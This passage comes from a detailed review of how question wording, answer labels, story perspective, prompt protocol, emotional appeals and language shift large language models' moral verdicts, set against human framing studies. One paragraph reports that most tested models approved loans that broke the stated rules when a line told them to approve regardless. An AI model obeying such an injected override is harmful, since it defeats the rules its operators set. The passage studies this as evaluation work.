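The next step is to ask both questions again with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". A pull toward the word "no" stays the same when the order changes, while a pull toward the second option now favors "yes". With b₁ for the gap when "yes" comes first and b₂ for the gap when "no" does:

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

The two terms add up to b₁, the gap that an ordinary test would measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b₁ was −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. The model had a strong bias toward "no" and a weaker one toward whichever answer came second. When "no" came first, the two biases opposed each other and the gap fell to just under 50 points.

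Claude Haiku 4.5's word and position terms were −0.40 and −0.33, so it had a gap of 74 points with "yes" first and only about 7 with "no" first. A researcher who tested only the "no or yes" order would have concluded that Haiku had almost no yes–no bias.

The Sonnet 4.5 figures are less precise than they look because Huang used only the 43% of four-question sets in which all four replies had a readable verdict. The program could read over 95% of replies when "yes" came first, but only 56% to 74% when "no" did. The direction of the bias is clear, but the exclusions could have changed the sizes of the two terms.

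### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

The word term is still a mixture. A model that says "yes" to everything might like the word, or it might tend to affirm whatever it reads. To separate these, Huang replaced the answer words with arbitrary labels, such as the letters A and B, and told the model what each one meant. Here are four versions and the answers of three simple judges:

| Question | What the letters mean | Judge who supports the act | Judge who always affirms | Judge who always picks A |
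|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | A is yes, B is no | A | A | A |
| "Do you oppose?" | A is yes, B is no | B | A | A |
| "Do you approve?" | A is no, B is yes | B | B | A |
| "Do you oppose?" | A is no, B is yes | A | B | A |

Four more versions list B before A, which separates a preference for a label from a preference for its position. *Verdict attachment* is the preference for the affirmative (or negative) verdict that remains after averaging over all eight versions, which balances answer word, label and position.

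GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the largest verdict attachment, +0.42. Averaged over the eight versions, it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time and the negative one 29%. We calculated from Huang's figures that Luna said it approved of the course 57% of the time and opposed the same course 85% of the time. These shares add up to 142% when they should add up to 100%.

With plain "yes" and "no", averaged over both orders, Luna said that it approved 41% of the time and that it opposed 56% of the time. These add up to 97%, so it looked nearly consistent. Its gap with "yes" first, the ordinary check, was −0.08. Huang's table of results has several such cases:

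| Model, without reasoning | Ordinary check (b₁) | Verdict attachment, A/B | Verdict attachment, 1/2 | Verdict attachment, +/− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.39 |

Luna's verdict attachment was positive for all five sets of labels and all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. Sonnet 5's verdict attachment disappeared when the labels were plus and minus signs, so it may depend on the particular labels. The labels also introduced new biases. With letters, Sonnet 4.5 lost its bias toward affirming or rejecting but chose B about 70% of the time, an estimate based on only eleven dilemmas.

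Huang describes Luna's verdict attachment as hidden beneath its small yes–no gap. If so, something in the plain format must have pulled Luna about 45 points toward "no", enough to cancel its habit of affirming. Huang's other labels give little sign that the word "no" has this effect. Luna had no preference between the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" (+0.02), and it leaned toward "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). Alternatively, Luna may answer plain questions fairly consistently and make more mistakes when it has to translate a verdict into a code.

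A further test makes the +0.42 look even more dependent on the wording. For three configurations, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two full questions about opposite actions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13 with letters, +0.07 with numbers and +0.13 with signs, none of which was distinguishable from zero, while its ordinary gap grew from −0.08 to −0.35. With those questions, Luna's inconsistency would have been visible in the ordinary check but would barely have shown up in the lettered test.

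Approving and opposing aren't perfect opposites, which may explain part of this. A judge who sees merit on both sides of a dilemma could be inclined to agree with both questions. The same rewrite raised the gaps for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to −0.94 and −0.96, so their strong bias toward "no" doesn't depend on the words "approve" and "oppose". Luna's large verdict attachment does depend on those words.

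### Why easy cases make a judge look stable

The figures so far are averages over a fixed set of dilemmas, and an average depends on how hard the model finds them. If it is certain about a case, a small push from the wording won't change its answer. To allow for this, Huang fitted a curve to each model's answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In a separate set of questions, in 24 versions, the model rated how acceptable each course was on a numerical scale. The stance θ is the average difference between the two ratings, scaled to run from −1 to +1. *Susceptibility*, m, is how far the form of the question shifts the model, in the same units as θ. *Decisiveness*, s, sets how sharply the model's answers follow its stance. When s is small, the model switches from nearly always "against" to nearly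 always "for" as soon as θ passes zero.

The table gives the gap b for two invented models with the same susceptibility, m = −0.2:

| Dilemma | Gradual model (s = 0.2) | Decisive model (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced (θ = 0) | −0.46 | −0.96 |
| Moderate view (θ = 0.4) | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Strong view (θ = 0.8) | −0.04 | 0.00 |

The same two models would look very biased on a test made up of dilemmas like the first one and unbiased on a test made up of dilemmas like the last.

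Of the real models, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and Sonnet 4.5 had the most balanced dilemmas, with 17 and 18 of the 18 in the main analysis close to balanced. Their word terms were +0.01 and −0.70, so easy cases can't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini's estimated susceptibility to the answer word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. That is good evidence that the susceptibility is small, but the interval includes values as large as Sonnet 4.6's −0.11, which Huang treats as a real bias. The same GPT-5.4 mini configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22, so it is "robust" only in how it handles words and positions.

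Gemini 3 Flash also had a small word term (−0.06), but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close to balanced for it. On the fitted curve, its gap on an evenly balanced dilemma would be about 53 points toward "no". This estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few dilemmas and its interval nearly reaches zero. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was so small (0.03) that the data were inconclusive.

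Decisiveness is distinct from temperature, although lowering the temperature also makes answers firmer. Every model ran at temperature 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open-weight models, whose token probabilities Huang could read directly, reasoning roughly halved s without changing the randomness of the final choice.

Huang tested the fitted curves by predicting Haiku 4.5's gaps on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes-or-no answers to them. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. These averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. Assuming that the position term would stay at its old value of −0.33 would have been more accurate than using the curve. The idea that easy cases hide a bias is sound, but this test gives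 only modest support for the fitted numbers.

### What requested reasoning changed

A model asked to reason may not do so. On the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. A study that reports only the requested setting can therefore attribute an effect, or the lack of one, to reasoning that never took place.

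The largest changes came where models did write out working:

| Model and change in setting | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none to 8,000-token budget | −0.70 to −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.07 | +0.04 to −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none to 8,000-token budget | −0.40 to −0.28 | −0.33 to −0.15 | +0.04 to −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5, none to maximum | −0.23 to −0.06 | −0.09 to +0.02 | +0.05 to −0.02 |
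| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none to maximum | −0.15 to −0.16 | −0.13 to −0.02 | −0.01 to −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none to high | +0.01 to +0.10 | 0.00 to +0.01 | +0.22 to +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none to high | −0.03 to −0.02 | −0.05 to −0.08 | +0.42 to +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 became less sensitive to both the answer word and its position. Sonnet 4.6 nearly lost its position effect but kept its preference for "no". Huang collected the data for Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting about two weeks after the rest, so the drift in hosted models described earlier could have contributed. The program initially failed to parse a third of the model's replies, but a looser parsing rule recovered almost all of them and the conclusion did not change.

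GPT-5.4 mini's ordinary gap rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 on the low setting, then fell to +0.11 on the high one. Luna's ordinary gap hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, an improvement that isn't visible in the ordinary gap. Even on the high setting, Luna wrote no working on 62% of the plain yes–no questions, compared with about 20% of the lettered ones, which may be why only the lettered results changed.

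This agrees with *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, which tested cues added to the prompt and found that reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and of users' stated preferences, but strengthened the effect of worked examples.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's free-text test removes the answer code by having models describe in their own words what they would do. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then separately recorded which course of action each reply chose, or that it chose neither.

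The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. They recorded the same choice in all 22,471 replies where both found a decision, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made one. Reversing the order of the options shown to the judges, or giving the options neutral labels, changed none of the recorded choices. Huang read 120 of the hardest replies without seeing the judges' answers, and disagreed with the judges much more often about whether a reply had made a decision than about which option it chose.

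This high agreement shows that the written decisions were clear. To check whether they also reflect a settled view, Huang compared them with the numerical ratings. Both methods ranked the dilemmas similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.87. But correlation doesn't detect a shift that is the same for every dilemma, so a model could be more cautious whenever it writes freely and the correlation would still be high. Ratings aren't neutral either. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared yes-or-no judgments with ratings on a continuous scale and found a consistent negative bias.

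Still, free text followed by transcription lets developers who use models as labelers separately test the step that turns a reply into a label, by swapping the judge's options or adding a second judge. Free text also allows replies that commit to neither course.

### Twelve stories and no matched people

The 1.35 million trials give very precise estimates for these dilemmas, but much weaker evidence about others. Huang's intervals treat each dilemma as an independent case. The main analysis covers 18 of the twenty dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Several of the 18 are versions of the same story with acting and not acting swapped, so there are only twelve different stories. Huang's simulations suggest that the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time, but the simulations also treat the 18 dilemmas as independent. Small effects whose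 intervals barely exclude zero therefore deserve little weight. Large effects, such as Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no", don't depend on how the dilemmas are counted.

The stories were also published before the models' release, so the training data may include them. A model trained on discussions of a dilemma might have a firmer view of it than of a new one, which would make its wording sensitivity look smaller. The ten new dilemmas reduce this concern a little for Haiku 4.5, because five of them were newly written stories about AI and the model's gaps there were about the same size.

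Huang's human figures, which cover 19 of the twenty dilemmas, are only context, because no people answered the altered questions. The models' ratings account for about half of the variation in how often Cheung and colleagues' participants chose the option with better results, so models and people roughly agree about which dilemmas favor that option. This agreement doesn't show whether models or people change their answers more when the form of the question changes.

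The closest human figure is the 4.6-point gap between "yes" and "no" that Cheung and colleagues found on everyday cases. Like Luna's −0.08, it is a total, and Luna had a small total under one format but a large bias under another. People might also have preferences for words, positions or verdicts that cancel out. Testing this would require giving people the same crossed set of questions, with each person seeing only a few versions so that they don't notice the pattern.

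## Retelling the story and changing the answer format

Huang changed the question but kept each story fixed, while Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the stories. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each of 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged every edited version once, for a total of 129,156 judgments. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information.

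| Family | Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Surface | Remove a background sentence | The narrator's height, age and weight | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | A conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Persuasion | Narrator admits a habit | She has reacted this way before | 12.1% |
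| Persuasion | Other people blame the narrator | Most people say she overreacted | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | Narrator defends himself | He did nothing wrong | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | Narrator describes the other person's habits | She always expects others to pay | 10.6% |
| Persuasion | Narrator blames herself | She feels she messed up | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | Other people support the narrator | Everyone says he did the right thing | 9.1% |
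| Point of view | Retell in the third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Point of view | Keep the first person but drop the forum's language | "AITA for..." becomes "Am I at fault for..." | 21.3% |

On average, surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive edits 10.8% and changes in point of view 24.3%. The surface edits probably had some effect beyond noise, because the study's estimate of the noise floor, 4% to 13%, is too high, as explained earlier. The flip rate for changes in point of view is far above the floor however it is calculated.

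### Is a retold story the same question?

The 24.3% doesn't isolate the effect of changing the narrator, because the models judged the retold posts with a different question and different answer labels. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and offered the forum's verdicts, such as "NTA" for "Not the Asshole". For the third-person versions, it offered labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Oh and Demberg found that new labels alone can change a model's answers.

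The first-person rewrite keeps the same narrator, yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped, only six percentage points fewer than in the third-person version. Most of the instability therefore probably comes from something other than who is speaking, such as the new labels or the missing references to the forum. The forum's name is a clue to the likely verdict because its users usually side with the narrator. Testing the original posts with the new question and labels would have separated these causes.

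*ABHBench* (2026) tests perspective more cleanly. It casts the model as an android that must decide whether to shoot, then rewrites the prompt in the third person while keeping the dialogue, images and answer labels the same. The change in perspective altered the models' decisions. But saying what you would do is different from judging what someone else should do, so this result doesn't show that models judge a retold Reddit post inconsistently.

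People's attitudes also shifted with a story's perspective in an experiment reported in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (2012), where 120 participants read a story told from the viewpoint of one of two characters with opposing goals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits did not change whose side of the story was told, so this experiment gives no human baseline for those edits.

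By Sher and McKenzie's standard, two versions are equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant from the choice between them. A retold post may fail this test, because a narrator with a stake in the verdict may leave out unflattering facts, while a neutral reporter has less reason to. The rewriting can also change the facts. In one example, a woman keeps a gaming chair after a breakup. The man is "my ex" in her account but "their partner" in the third-person version, which also drops his gender. The breakup may matter to whether she should return the chair.

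The human check described earlier can't settle the question, because it covered only 100 of roughly 32,000 edited posts. If van Nuenen and Sachdeva spread that sample evenly over the eleven edits, about 18 of the posts were retold from a new point of view. No people gave moral judgments on the edited posts, so a human flip rate of 5% and one of 30% are both possible.

Changing the point of view made verdicts much less predictable but produced only a small framing effect, partly because the flips cancelled out. Of the 5,640 verdicts that flipped, 45% did not change whether the narrator was at fault, such as those that moved from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. Of the rest, 1,852 went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way. Whether the narrator was to blame changed in 13% of about 23,200 judgments, but the net shift toward blame was less than 3 percentage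 points.

### When self-defence backfires

The persuasive edits add claims that could fairly affect a verdict, so the flips they cause don't count as inconsistency. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Adding the narrator's own claim of innocence raised that share by 1.9 points, although the edit was meant to lower it.

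In one post, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally said that no one was at fault. After an edit replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Another explanation is that the edit removed evidence in his favor, because a man who wonders if he was unfair seems more considerate than one who is sure he wasn't. A human reader might make the same inference. Either way, the result doesn't fit a simple tendency to flatter the narrator.

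### Which posts flip

Verdicts flipped most often, 54.0% of the time, when the original verdict blamed no one. The rate was 50.6% when it blamed everyone, 29.8% when it blamed only the narrator and 8.9% when it blamed only the other person. This order makes sense, since a model is most likely to blame no one when neither side has broken an obvious rule, and a small hint can then change the verdict. But the rates are doubtful. The models blamed only the other person in 55.6% of the original verdicts, so these four figures imply an average flip rate of at least 18%, while the paper's average for all edits is 12.4%. The paper also gives a rate of 30.2% elsewhere, not 54.0%, for posts where no one was at fault.

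Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts which verdicts will flip. They had each model judge each of 200 unedited posts 15 times and calculated the entropy of its verdicts, scaled so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means all five possible verdicts equally often. The correlation between this score and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. The lower figures are safer to rely on because they come from separate runs for measuring uncertainty and counting flips.

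The fitted curves show where the edits matter most:

| Uncertainty score | Equivalent split between two verdicts | Disagreement if asked again | Predicted flip rate after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98 to 2 | 3% | 15–25% |
| 0.4 | 65 to 35 | 45% | 35–55% |

On the uncertain posts, the edits flipped verdicts about as often as asking the model again would have. The edits had a clearer effect on posts where the model had seemed sure. A developer who threw out every label on which a model wavered would therefore remove a lot of noise, but might keep many of the labels that depend on how someone told the story. These are predictions from only 200 posts, and the calculations in the table assume that the model's doubt is always between two verdicts.

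### Changing how the model must answer

The study's last set of changes was to the protocol, meaning how the model receives its instructions and gives its answer. The standard protocol had the model give a verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. One alternative reversed that order. Another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions. The third sent the post without instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted each free-form reply into one of the five verdicts.

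The table shows how often each protocol changed the verdict across 100 unedited posts. The first column of figures shows how often three runs under the standard prompt disagreed on the full set of posts.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
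| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the same question again, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions were moved to another part of the prompt.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any other factor they tested, but their sample exaggerates the difference. They chose equal numbers of posts from the four main verdict categories, so in half the posts GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts flip most easily. They also chose the posts using a single GPT-4.1 run. If that run gave an unusual verdict, GPT-4.1 would probably change it when asked again. The 22.8% flip rate for putting the explanation first therefore can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits, and the balanced sample has no baseline for how often verdicts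 flip when the same prompt is repeated.

Across all 1,200 original and edited posts, structured formats agreed on 67.6% of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). All three protocols agreed on only 35.7%. The 35.7% figure almost certainly includes the free-form replies, because the three structured formats gave the same verdict 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

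Some of the disagreement with the free-form replies comes from how they were sorted by verdict. Two people who sorted 59 replies agreed with each other on 67.8% of them, but with GPT-4.1-mini on only 47.5% and 55.9%. GPT-4.1-mini sorted 40% of the replies into "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the two people. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

Sorting errors alone cannot explain how much less often models blamed the narrator without instructions. The share of verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% under the standard prompt to 9.2% with no instructions. Of the flips in whether the narrator was at fault, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 newly blamed them. A chatbot that often blames the narrator in a test may do so much less when a user simply pastes in a story. Huang found that free-form replies nearly always made a clear choice,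 but those prompts named two courses of action and asked the model what it would do.

### What the reasoning traces showed

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also collected 9,831 reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, from three models under the structured protocols. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label whether each trace included a recheck of the conclusion, such as considering the other person's side again. The verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time on posts where the traces included a recheck under all three protocols, compared with 76.2% where none did.

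The models may recheck more when a case is difficult, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes a verdict less stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva support this reading by noting that when one model rechecked a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time. But the paper gives two figures for how common rechecking is overall, 45.8% and 85.6%. If the second is right, the 85.2% is about what chance would produce.

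Rechecking was also often superficial. The labelling model marked only 28.4% of the traces as containing a serious attempt to test the conclusion, and in 58.3% the model had taken a side before weighing both people's positions. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, had the fewest serious checks (14.0%) and the highest flip rate of the reasoning models (22.9%). Claude had the most serious checks (50.0%), but its flip rate of 18.3% was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1, which had far fewer serious checks.

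### Emotional stories under explicit rules

Emotional stories had almost no effect when models had clear rules to apply, as Chun and Elkins found in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026). They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. One case concerns a mortgage refinancing, for which the applicant needs a credit score of at least 680:

| Version | Credit score | Added text | Correct decision |
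|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 672 | A vivid account of hardship and danger | Deny |
| Neutral | 672 | A passage of similar length about a botanical garden | Deny |
| Changed evidence | 700 | | Approve |

Eight models judged each version 20 times at temperature 0.7. The emotional text changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral text (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Decisions flipped in 2.9% of matched pairs, about equally in both directions. When the evidence changed, the models reached the right decision 82.2% of the time, so they weren't just repeating one answer.

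The prompts told models to ignore the emotional text, so Chun and Elkins removed that instruction in stages. In the hardest version, they deleted the rules against considering personal stories and put the applicant's statement among the facts of the case. The approval rate rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8.

This result is compatible with the instability of the Reddit verdicts. The headline figures of 24.3% and −0.1 points aren't directly comparable, because the first is a flip rate and the second is a directional shift. The Reddit verdicts had a flip rate of 24.3% and a directional shift of about 2.6 points, compared with 2.9% and −0.1 points when an emotional plea was added. The experiments also made different changes. Adding an emotional plea is closer to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasive edits, which flipped 10.8% of verdicts, than to their changes in point of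 view and answer labels.

The remaining difference probably depends largely on how clear-cut the cases were. If an emotional story doubles the odds of approval, the chance of approval rises only from 1% to 2% when the rules make approval very unlikely, but from 50% to 67% when the case is evenly balanced. Chun and Elkins chose cases with one correct answer, and the four strongest commercial models agreed 99.7% of the time. The Reddit posts gave the models no threshold to apply, and the four models judging them agreed in only 70.8% of pairwise comparisons.

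Chun and Elkins' borderline cases fit this explanation, though weakly. When an applicant met every loan requirement by a tiny margin, the models always approved and the story had no effect. When a student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rule required "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9), which could be chance. Most of the rise came from two models, Llama-3-8B and Grok 4.1 Fast. For developers writing instructions for a model labeler, this suggests that a rule makes verdicts more stable only if it settles the case without further judgment.

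The models resisted emotional stories, but all except Claude Haiku 4.5 were swayed by a direct command. Adding a line that told them to approve regardless of the rules raised approvals from 33.8% to 84.8%. Emotional stories may have had so little effect because they give the model no new instruction to follow.

### Where the human figures come from

Chun and Elkins describe human framing effects as roughly 100 times larger than the effect they found in models. Cohen's *h*, a standardized difference between two percentages, was 0.003 for the models and 0.3 to 0.8 for people. But no people judged the nine cases, and the human range comes mainly from reviews of gain-and-loss framing, which includes the disease problem, and from a review of 48 studies of jurors told to disregard evidence. The juror studies are the closest match, with effects of 0.30 to 0.45, but jurors don't usually decide by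 checking one number against a threshold. A loan officer who sees a score of 672 and a minimum of 680 might also refuse every time, regardless of framing.

The "100 times" ratio is also fragile because its denominator is close to zero. At the edge of the models' interval, a shift of 1.7 points, *h* is about 0.036, and the lowest human figure is only about 8 times that.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), which reported the original experiment, found that judges upheld the decision at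 rates 45 percentage points apart for the two defendants. With only 31 judges, the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's character, so a developer who checked human raters by reading their explanations would have missed the effect of sympathy.

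Law students had also taken part in the experiment, and Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o behaved much like the students. Sympathy affected its decisions less than those of experienced judges but not clearly less than those of students, so whether the model looks steadier than people depends on the comparison group.

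## Asking in another language

People sometimes answer a moral dilemma differently in a foreign language than they would in their own, even when they understand it perfectly well. A translation replaces every word of the question but should not change the case it describes.

### The footbridge in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, had 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the dilemma about pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to save five others. They randomly assigned each person to read it in their native language or in a foreign language, which participants had started learning at 14 on average. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign language.

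A second experiment tested 725 students, some of them native Spanish speakers who had learned English and the others native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Each student also answered the milder dilemma about diverting the trolley with a switch.

| Choice | In native language | In foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man (native Spanish speakers) | 19% | 47% |
| Push the man (native English speakers) | 18% | 40% |
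| Throw the switch (both groups) | 81% | 80% |

Each group was more than twice as willing to push the man when asked in the language that was foreign to it. If reading Spanish had reminded people of the values of Spanish-speaking societies, it should have moved both groups' answers in the same direction.

Guessing doesn't explain the result either. People who struggle with a text might guess, which would pull any percentage toward 50%. About 81% of the foreign-language readers would have had to guess to raise the overall footbridge figure from 18% to 44%. That much guessing would also have cut the switch figure from 81% to about 56%, but it was 80%.

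Each student read the dilemmas in only one language, so we can only estimate a range for the flip rate. By the formula for separate groups, between 26% and 62% of people would have answered the footbridge dilemma differently in the other language.

### Why the language might matter

Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls emotion. Most people recoil from pushing a man to his death, but if the scene feels less vivid in a foreign language, they may give more weight to the number of lives saved. Throwing a switch is less upsetting, so there is less emotion for a foreign language to dull.

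Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, measured people's emotions as well as their choices. A foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas but changed choices only in the footbridge dilemma, and the drop in emotion did not account for that change. They proposed that people have less access to moral norms in a foreign language. Children learn most norms in their native language, so a dilemma in that language may bring the norms to mind more readily.

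Another possibility is that people think more carefully in a foreign language because they read it more slowly. Costa and colleagues gave some students three short reasoning problems. Those who solved none of them, and so were probably relying on intuition, were still 27 points more willing to push the man when using a foreign language, about the same increase as for everyone else. Slower reading therefore can't be the whole explanation.

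People also may not care more about saving lives when they use a foreign language. Some later experiments measured people's attachment to moral rules separately from their preference for the best outcome. According to the review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), both can weaken in a foreign language, and attachment to rules weakens more. The review also reports that people reading in a foreign language find selfish lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable, so they might judge the daughter who told her father that his dead dog was fine more harshly. This pattern fits the norm explanation better than the emotion one, because social norms condemn selfish lies and permit kind ones.

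### What later studies confirmed

Three meta-analyses have found the effect, mainly in *personal* dilemmas, in which the participant must harm someone directly. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found it across 38 experiments on moral decisions. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed it for personal dilemmas. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 9,672 participants and found an effect of 0.32 for personal dilemmas (Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d*). The effects for impersonal dilemmas such as the switch (0.11) and for judgments of everyday conduct (0.12) were not significantly different from zero.

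Under the conversion used earlier for wording effects, a *g* of 0.32 would raise the share who push the man from 20% to about 31%. The effect in Costa and colleagues' second experiment corresponds to a *g* of about 0.7, more than twice as large. Reviewers describe the pooled effect differently. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) calls the results of two of the meta-analyses small to moderate, while *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, puts the pooled effect for personal dilemmas below the usual threshold for "small".

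Evidence is also mixed on whether fluency weakens the effect. In Costa and colleagues' data, the foreign language raised willingness to push by 32 points among less proficient students and 20 points among more proficient ones. Stankovic and colleagues also found a weaker effect in people who rated their reading ability higher, but Circi and colleagues found no difference by proficiency. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues reviewed 57 experiments and found the footbridge effect in 90% of tests on people of intermediate proficiency, but only inconsistently in highly proficient people. Most of these studies relied on self-rated ability, which may explain some of the disagreement.

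The figure for everyday conduct is the most relevant for comparison with models, because the main experiment on models uses everyday stories. An effect of 0.12 would raise a share of 50% to only about 55%, and even that increase could be due to chance.

### Models in up to 107 languages

Researchers have often tested how well a model's answers in each language match those of people who speak it. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 self-driving-car dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They gave the dilemmas to 19 models, with the options in both orders, and compared the models' preferences with 40 million human answers. Few of the models matched people well overall. The match varied between languages, but it wasn't clearly worse in languages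 with few speakers. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

A match score can't show whether a model's verdict changes with the language. Suppose people spare the young over the elderly 90% of the time in one country and 70% in another. A model that spares the young 80% of the time in both countries' languages is 10 points off in each. A model that spares them 80% of the time in the first language and 60% in the second is also 10 points off in each, although its preference changes by 20 points.

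Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 newer open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used machine translations of two English collections of moral questions and one Chinese one, along with UniMoral, a collection for which speakers of each language had supplied the reference answers. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy on each type of verdict.

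On UniMoral, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They also scored highest in English on the English collections. On the Chinese collection, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese.

UniMoral didn't need translating, so bad translation can't explain the models' scores on it. The models may have applied the wrong norms in Hindi or understood the language poorly. If UniMoral's answers are roughly balanced, the Hindi score also suggests that many models may have fallen back on a single verdict, which would be a bias in how they answer rather than a different moral view. On a balanced set of two-way questions, always giving the same verdict scores 0.33, while random guessing scores about 0.5.

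### Separating the story from the reasoning

A model given a story in Chinese usually writes its reasoning in Chinese too. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. They used 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection, and translated each set into the other language. The models reasoned in the language the prompt specified, then said whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Nine reasoning models completed all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

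This is how often Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, blamed the narrators of the Reddit posts:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
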